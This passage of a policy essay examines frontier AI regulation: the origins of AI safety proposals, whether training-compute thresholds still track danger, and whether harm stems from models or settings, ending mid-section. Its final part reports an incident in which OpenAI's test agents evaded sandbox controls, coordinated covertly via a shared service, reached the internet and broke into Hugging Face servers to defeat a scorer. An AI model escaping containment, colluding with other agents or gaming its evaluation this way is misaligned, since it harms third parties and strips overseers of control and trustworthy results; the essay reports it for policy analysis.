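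Open release raises a similar problem, because an emergency order would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded a model's weights and was working alone. The Secretary would have to act before publication, when it may be hardest to show that a catastrophe is imminent. An order could stop the release, and would by default also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The bill also treats publishing the weights as a substantial modification, so the developer must issue a new report by the time it publishes them.

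## Whether the field's disciplines shaped its policy proposals

The frontier rules described so far put duties on developers, not on the employers and hospitals that use AI. Some critics trace this to the computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers who built the field of AI safety. In their account, these founders led the field to look for danger in the AI systems themselves, and governments then adopted its proposals.

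Three things would have to be true for this explanation to hold:

1. People from those disciplines dominated the field.
2. Members of the field wrote the proposals that became law.
3. People from other disciplines would have proposed something else.

### Who works on AI safety

Critics often cite *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The paper describes AI safety as an epistemic community, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) defines as a network of experts with an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The 2020 paper gives the example of the nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences.

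Ahmed and colleagues studied four ways the community spreads its ideas: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives or works. Ethnography is good for finding out how ideas travel, but it isn't designed to count people's degrees. The researchers chose not to examine other groups concerned about AI in depth, so the study offers no comparison.

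Ahmed said more about disciplines in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Her team began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Most people drawn to the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, such as *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ahmed thought the community was less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests. This fits the critics' account, but she gave no figures, and one donor's interests may not represent the whole field.

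David Krueger, an AI professor, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed work on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". AI safety grew up largely outside universities, with its own training programmes, funders and forums. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, calls the field a "space between fields", in which people with hybrid credentials connect universities to AI companies.

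### How the field's ideas reached governments

Ahmed told Overthink that the community had set up its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, which supplied the media and policymakers with surveys. Researchers posted work on web forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's ideas. The careers website 80,000 Hours directed readers to jobs at AI companies and in the UK government. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and a fairly small group had an outsized influence on policy.

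Her main example of that influence is that members of the community warned policymakers that someone might buy enough computing power to help build a biological weapon. She connects this fear to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which drew on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. In her view, work on such measures left less time for regulating AI in everyday life.

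*Activism by the AI Community* lists five factors that help an epistemic community to shape policy, and three were present in 2023. The issue was uncertain and prominent, since ChatGPT had appeared months before. The experts had access to decision-makers, and policy was at an early and technical stage. The other two factors, agreement within the policy field and greater credibility and cohesion than rival groups, are harder to judge. None of the five factors is about what the experts studied, so an equally cohesive group of lawyers with the same access might have had just as much influence.

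It is also unclear how much influence the community had. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) noted that a bipartisan group of US senators had just published an AI policy plan that drew attention mainly for its focus on innovation. The plan did include a section on guarding against risks.

### The gap between safety and ethics research

If training in a particular discipline led people to worry about catastrophe, researchers who study catastrophic risk and researchers who study bias should come from different disciplines. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured how separately the two groups work, but not which disciplines their members trained in.

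Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

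In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same type. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the authors' labels at random.

The separation is real but less complete than the headline figure implies. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent used terms from both lists in their work. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But they still lie on 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide.

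Nine of the twelve conferences are for machine learning or language processing, so many people on both sides are probably computer scientists. This counts against the idea that computer science by itself makes people focus on catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

Their study also misses much of the writing that matters for policy. They left out journals, preprints and company reports, and many safety researchers publish first on the web forum LessWrong, according to Transformer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) was a white paper, so the study excludes it too.

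*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) compared the subjects of safety and ethics research. The researchers used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and put each paper in one class. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers and 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. The definitions produced part of this result, because the researchers told the model to class work on discrimination as ethics and work on misuse or loss of control as safety.

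The same study found that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, a result that depends less on the definitions. People who measure models for a living may readily think of rules based on measuring them. This finding is the best support in either study for the historical claim, but neither tested whether such habits affected anyone's policy proposals.

### Who wrote the proposals

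*Frontier AI Regulation* lists the employers of its 24 authors but not their degrees. Eight were affiliated with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. Two worked at the law firm Akin Gump, and most of the others at universities and think tanks. One came from the Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the public-input experiment with Anthropic that year. Three of the six lead authors were from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including Cullen O'Keefe, who later answered the argument that safety is not a model property.

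Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute only as "an initial way" to identify the most advanced models. They wanted the definition to account for other features, such as better data and algorithms, and admitted that it was not yet precise enough for a law. They also asked companies, governments and others to develop the safety standards together.

The main papers on compute thresholds came from overlapping groups of researchers. Heim and Koessler wrote theirs at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where four of the 2023 authors also had posts. Koessler wrote about risk thresholds with two of those four, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. Pistillo and colleagues published their defence of compute thresholds in a law journal.

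The critics are right that a small, connected group wrote much of the early case for these rules. But the group also had legal and policy expertise from the start, which accounts that focus only on computer science, mathematics and philosophy leave out.

California later drew on a wider range of people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) grew out of advice that Governor Newsom sought after vetoing SB 1047. Its 23 authors worked at universities or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and none listed an AI company as an affiliation. Of the 24 people who reviewed the draft, eight worked at law schools and four at schools of government or public policy. The reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, a leading critic of model-level safety, and three people who had co-written the 2023 paper.

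This group still accepted thresholds, which it called "often imperfect but necessary tools". It mentioned training compute and the number of users as possible measures, and wanted legislators to be able to replace a measure as well as update its threshold figure. It also recommended whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release. It drew its evidence from the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy.

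The report is a weak test of what other disciplines would have proposed, because Bommasani and colleagues understood the governor to be asking mainly about frontier models. They left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. People asked for advice on frontier models will probably write about them, whatever they studied. A better test would ask separate groups of lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists how to reduce harm from AI, without telling them what to focus on.

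### Other explanations for the same rules

At least four other explanations could account for the rules. The table lists what one would expect if each were true, and some of the evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The field's disciplines | Computer scientists favour rules on models, and people from other disciplines favour rules on uses | Computer scientists are prominent on both sides, and lawyers helped with the proposals on models |
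| Ease of legal definition | Legislators choose a number over a description, whoever advises them | California dropped a clause on equivalent performance and New York one on distilled models, and both kept 10^26 |
| The small number of developers | Rules use any convenient measure that picks out the leading firms | Three states add a revenue test to the compute threshold |
| Company interest | Companies accept light duties and resist heavy ones | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic has promoted its own federal bill |
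| Focus on catastrophic harm | People who fear mass casualties favour rules on models, whatever they studied | SB 1047 addressed mass casualties, while the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also covered discrimination |

The critics' disciplines are the clearest evidence against the first explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists. So is Jed Brown, who wanted Coloradans to be able to sue over automated decisions. Some of Ahmed's criticisms rely on computer scientists, including Deborah Raji, who studies AI systems that don't work as their makers claim and who helped write the California report.

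Philosophy can also lead to a concern with harms other than catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses a philosophical method to argue that the field should cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. It also gives evidence that safety researchers often define their goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophes from future systems.

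That narrower goal best explains which harms the rules cover. Wang traces the goal to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things, and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people. The small number of developers doesn't explain the choice of harms, since a legislature could also require those companies to test for hiring bias.

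But a fear of mass casualties doesn't explain why the rules use training compute as the trigger. A government with the same fear could focus on the sale of toxic chemicals or synthetic DNA. Better explanations are that a compute threshold is easy to define and that there are few developers. Legislators can write 10^26 operations into a statute in one line, whereas xAI attacked Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as too vague.

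Company interests probably had their greatest effect on how heavy the duties are. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but the lighter laws that followed use the same 10^26 figure, so the number was not the main obstacle. Companies can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), argue more broadly that a few wealthy industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish about the industry's power. Yet the 2023 paper, which had many company authors, judged self-regulation insufficient and discussed licensing. Licensing would have been a heavy burden, though large companies could have borne it more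 easily than small ones.

None of this explains why people in the field cared so much about catastrophe. Money and personal ties may be part of the answer. According to Transformer, AI safety funding is dominated by donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers and funders often live in the same few cities and know one another socially. The critics' history therefore describes a community with shared priorities more convincingly than it describes three academic disciplines.

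### Whether an idea's origin matters

Defenders can answer that an idea's origin doesn't show that it is wrong. If a threshold of 10^26 operations picks out the dangerous models, it makes no difference who first suggested it. This reply works well against the most sweeping historical arguments. Silva and Oduro, for instance, follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing much of AI safety's thinking to the eugenics movement. Even if that history is right, a regulator can't use it to judge whether a particular model would help someone make a nerve agent.

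The critics argue more persuasively that an idea's origin helps explain which alternatives nobody examined. Ahmed told Overthink that the community had "taken a bunch of solutions off the table", such as deciding that some tasks don't need AI at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say this can happen because a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert, and so whom politicians consult. If bias researchers don't count as safety experts, officials writing a safety law may never hear their proposals.

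Whether the field's disciplines shaped its policy proposals can be checked against the options those proposals compared. Heim and Koessler compared training compute only with other ways of deciding which models to examine, so their comparison could not show whether examining models is the best place to start. But they had not overlooked other kinds of regulation, because they also wanted rules at the point of use, which they assigned to other laws.

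Companies' safety frameworks are a clearer case of a neglected option. Most have no threshold for discrimination, according to Silva and Oduro. But NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Other developers could have done something similar.

A particular fairness test is easier to turn into an engineering requirement than justice in general. A developer could, for example, apply the US 80 per cent guideline on hiring to its model's interview recommendations for equally qualified men and women. Some might still object that fairness is too vague for a technical threshold, and Roytburg and Miller report a common complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into engineering requirements.

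## Whether training compute still tracks danger

Compute thresholds are useful only if the models trained with the most compute are still the most likely to be dangerous. Developers have changed their training methods a good deal since legislators chose 10^25 and 10^26, and supporters of thresholds admit that this matters. Erben and colleagues write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still regard training compute as the best sign of a model's abilities available to regulators before release.

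### Doing the same with less

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations is the first that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and better methods then cut the compute needed for this ability to a third each year. A developer would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The ability passes below the EU's threshold of 10^25 once the requirement has fallen tenfold:

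years = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year, a model that needs ten times the EU's threshold today will need only the threshold amount in about 1.3 years (log 10 ÷ log 6). After that, a developer could build an equally dangerous model without triggering the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

The actual rate is uncertain. The nine-month doubling that Pistillo and colleagues cite is a gain of about 2.5 times a year, which would give the EU two and a half years. Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) suggests faster progress. Eighteen months after OpenAI launched GPT-4, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. If such a model had trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, it would have used about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twenty-seventh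 of GPT-4's estimated total, which would be a ninefold gain each year. This probably overstates the gain, because a small model can match a large one on popular benchmarks and still contain much less knowledge.

Better estimates would require ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time to see how much it contributed. Erben and colleagues call these experiments prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could fund some themselves.

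Efficient training methods help the leading companies too, and so far the industry has tended to use them to build larger models rather than to reduce compute. If that continues, a new ability will usually appear first in a very large model, above the compute threshold. It will spread later to models trained with less compute, which fall below the threshold. How much this matters depends on whether the ability is still dangerous by then. By 2029, hospitals may have fixed the software flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, but people will be no more resistant to nerve agents.

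### More ability from later training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to an analysis by Epoch AI and contributors from Google DeepMind, a company the rules cover. If better pre-training were the only change, legislators could adjust the threshold periodically. Epoch thinks the larger problem is that developers now improve models in other ways, and nobody knows how much ability each method adds for a given amount of compute.

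One of these is reasoning training, which teaches a finished language model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers among the many it tries. Epoch compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check these estimates, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

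Epoch's database puts GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If o1-high took 10 per cent more, its total would be about 4.2 × 10^25, far below California's threshold. In Hyperdimensional's view, SB 1047, a bill meant for the next generation of frontier models, would not have covered two other versions of o1 either. Epoch also estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than OpenAI's older GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would put the older model first.

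The thresholds now in law count reasoning training, but they give every operation the same weight, although some add much more ability than others. This weakness may matter less over time for the largest developers. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. A company that started with one-tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training would be using equal amounts within about seven months. After that, further growth in reasoning training would add substantially to the total and push more models over the thresholds. The weakness would remain for a developer that adds a little reasoning training to a modest model.

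Legal thresholds also leave out inference compute, the operations a trained model performs when it runs. More time or better tools can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's general model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases. AISI likewise expected a higher token limit to improve models' results in its cyber tests.

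A regulator can account for the capabilities that tools and inference compute add by testing models with good tools and ample inference compute in the second stage, but this only covers models that reach that stage.

### Small models made from large ones

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", is a more serious problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. DistilBERT was a small model from before the chatbot era, so the ratio may not hold for a modern model's most difficult skills. But distillation is now common, and Meta used it to make the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

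Producing a distilled model takes computation to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs, and train the student. Legal definitions typically count only the student's training, though the EU also counts generating synthetic data. A student trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore fall below the EU's threshold even if training its teacher took 10^27, over a hundred times as many.

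Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would close this gap, but it would also put every model distilled from a frontier model over the threshold, including one small enough to run on a phone and trained only to summarise emails. A legislature could avoid this by covering a student only if it retains its teacher's dangerous abilities, but that would require testing each student.

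The gap matters most when the student and teacher models belong to different companies. When OpenAI distils its own model, the smaller model may not need a separate report, but regulators already know OpenAI. A company that collects answers from another company's model and trains on them may have done nothing to bring itself to a regulator's attention.

### Deciding what counts as training

A model's training compute depends on which operations are counted. Synthetic data can be text that one model writes to train another, but the developers of Kimi K2 had models create entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Models can also sort and filter data that people wrote. Reinforcement learning may rely on reward models, which judge answers during training. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical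 Olympiad, yet Epoch AI says existing rules leave out the compute used for them.

The invented developer in this table could be above or below California's threshold of 10^26, depending on what counts.

| Computation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Reasoning training | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
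| Training and running reward models | 1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Work lost when training runs failed | 1 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 |

SB 53 clearly counts the first two rows, which leave the model below the threshold. If it counted all five, the model would be covered. Erben and colleagues propose counting whatever directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters. That would probably exclude the failed runs, since the developer threw that work away, and it would be debatable whether reward models count. Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition also gives developers a reason to look for designs that comply on paper but avoid the count.

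Still, the highest total in the table is only 35 per cent above the one California would use, or about eleven weeks of growth in the largest training runs. The developer's next model would probably cross the threshold under any definition. Distillation, by contrast, can leave out 99 per cent of the computation behind a model.

Updates raise the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and updates it every month with another 5 × 10^24. SB 53 counts later modifications, so the fifth update would make it a frontier model, even if that update only corrects its spelling. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, describes the relevant computation as work to improve a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", which seems to exclude any computation used to learn from users after release.

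### An early critic

The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised many of these objections before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that small models were increasingly beating much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

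Those comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 80 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion. The models she compared also differed in age, so the examples mostly show that methods improve over time.

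Later events supported much of the rest of Hooker's argument. Hooker wrote that extra computation while a model is in use could greatly change its risk, and reasoning models soon made this a routine way to improve performance. She complained that the rules didn't specify how to count operations, and a year later Erben and colleagues still found no standard method. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would emerge at a given scale. Erben and colleagues partly agree. They say compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but is an unreliable guide to any single task. A regulator worried about one ability, such as weapons guidance, needs to predict performance on that specific task.

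Other parts of the essay are now out of date. No model in use at the time met the American threshold of 10^26, and Hooker warned that a threshold set too high would become "decorative". A model passed 10^26 within a year. She also doubted that greater risk would come from compute alone. The models that completed AISI's cyber ranges in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have some of the largest computing budgets in the industry. That doesn't prove that compute produced their abilities, but no small developer's model is known to have completed the ranges earlier.

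Hooker also noted that models far below the thresholds produce toxic text and leak private data. No adjustment to a threshold for frontier models would solve these problems, and other laws have to deal with them.

### Catching too many models

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations, and two had used more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of each later year. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

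| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

To make the forecast, they projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90 per cent interval. This was a fairly easy test, because they had used data from those years to build the method.

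Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 is compatible with these figures. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, so they may miss some. But Kumar and Manning point out that not every model above 10^25 would fall under the EU's rules. For instance, some will be available only in China, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. There will also be fewer companies than models, because one developer may release several a year.

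Even so, 165 models would be far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine. The Center for Data Innovation calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk. The cost depends on what the rules require. Publishing a short report on each of 81 models is a modest burden for the industry, but testing whether each one gives weapons guidance would be expensive.

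A fixed threshold can therefore catch too many harmless models and miss dangerous ones in the same year. Hyperdimensional observed that raising the threshold catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. Lowering it does the reverse.

### Moving the number

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware (ai-act-law.eu). That wording leaves the timing largely to the Commission. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had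 not committed to one. It also reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. In late August the Center for Data Innovation still gave the figure as 10^25.

In the United States, the dispute is over a proposal for a lower threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said in October 2026 that the bill Anthropic had drafted would treat every model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He predicted that it would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

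Sacks is right that the largest training runs now exceed 10^25 operations. But if methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 in late 2024, a few months before the first model of that size came out. The lower threshold would therefore mainly add models about as good as the best of two years earlier. Whether these models need federal rules depends on what tests of the older ones found, and on whether developers have made the newer ones more capable through distillation or reasoning training.

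### Following the leaders

Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. If the rule covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, a record of 10^27 would put the threshold at 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028, though their 90 per cent intervals run from 6 to 35.

Developers need to know the threshold before they start training, but their rivals keep the size of their runs secret. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. One exceptionally large run could still raise the threshold and exempt many other models. Erben and colleagues would reduce that risk by tying the threshold to the overall trend among frontier models. Hooker preferred a percentile of the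 models released each year. A rule for the top 5 per cent would cover 10 models out of 200 but 50 out of 1,000, so the regulator's workload would vary with the number of releases.

All these rules let older abilities escape scrutiny. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. Relative position may matter more for a new kind of cyberattack, since defenders can use the best models too, but it matters much less for nerve agents.

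### Adding other evidence

Hooker also wanted to replace compute as the sole measure with an index of several. Epoch AI would combine compute with automated benchmarks and expert testing. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on the relevant capabilities. Any of these could cover a distilled model that a compute threshold misses.

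The drawback is that a regulator can't know a model's capabilities without testing it, and the compute threshold was meant to avoid testing every model. Cheap public benchmarks could serve as another rough filter. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, mainly to catch false reports. This would also draw attention to models whose developers had reported their compute accurately but used it more efficiently. A developer could try to avoid attention by keeping its model's scores low, but this would also make the model harder to sell.

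A threshold based on the number of users would cover a small model that millions of people rely on. It would work poorly for weapons guidance, where one user may be enough to cause serious harm.

As frontier models improve, more developers should be able to rebut the EU's presumption by showing that their own models are far less capable. Rebuttals spare harmless models from extra duties, but they create more work for the developers who write them and the officials who check them. They also do nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, because no developer has a reason to volunteer for those duties.

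### A first filter

Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. If so, a threshold near the highest compute levels still gives regulators an inexpensive way to identify, before training begins, which models to check for new dangers.

The regulator can also use these findings to anticipate what smaller models may soon be able to do. If a model trained with 10^27 operations can guide weapons work, and training methods become three to six times more efficient each year, models trained with 10^26 may be able to do the same in 1.3 to 2.1 years. A government could use that time to prepare, though distillation could shorten it.

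Low training compute is not evidence that a model is safe, because the developer may have distilled it from a dangerous one. Compute also can't show which of two large models is more dangerous, or whether either can help with a particular weapon. Erben and colleagues say the EU's threshold doesn't have to be perfect, since the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. The three American states' laws have no equivalent provision.

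## Whether harm comes from the model or from its setting

Even a perfect way of finding the most capable models would be of limited use if their abilities rarely led to harm outside tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse depends mostly on the setting, while defenders of model-level rules think the model contributes enough to be worth regulating. To separate the two influences, a researcher would change either the model or the setting while keeping the other the same. One experiment and several accidents in 2025 and 2026 come fairly close to this.

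### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models do well on written tests of biology, including questions meant for experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners with practical work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Everyone could search the internet. A randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had no access to AI.

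The tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants worked with a type that isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

Because so few people finished, this result is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

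Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by about 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed without AI, about 87 would succeed with it, with a plausible range from 46 to 155.

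The trial supports the critics' view that a high test score can exaggerate what a model enables people to do. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells makes the skill easier for a beginner to learn.

But the trial can't settle the matter for current models. Most of the participants' models dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only on day 28. Newer biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and users may have become better at getting help from AI. The trial also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more. However, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as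 a worst-case estimate.

In biology, a person has to apply the model's answer with their own manual skill and judgement before it can cause harm. An AI agent can break into a computer without a person doing this, so one would expect its abilities to carry over to the real world more directly.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were impossible because the flaw the model was supposed to use offered no way in. OpenAI ran each agent on an isolated virtual computer and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

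Agents that couldn't solve their tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They got around OpenAI's controls, left messages for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet. The AI evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and one from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

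The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Many already had the answers but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had found them, and they were trying to defeat that check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The model was part of the problem. Most of the activity came from a research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and the training reinforced this behaviour. In the July test, some agents recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined anyway, while others refused.

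OpenAI also missed several chances to stop them:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security alert led staff to agents misusing the shared service during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.
- 5 July: another alert revealed that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and repaired it.
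- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 19 July: a further alert started the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in the next day.

Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not used its monitoring of models' written reasoning in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

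OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is striking evidence that the setting matters, although OpenAI designed the comparison itself after the event. It also suggests that a developer controls much of that setting.

METR's review can't independently confirm most of OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its response to the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records.

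Independent testing can go wrong too. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests run by outside evaluators, including AISI. A law that requires more testing would therefore also need to require that it be done in secure places.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

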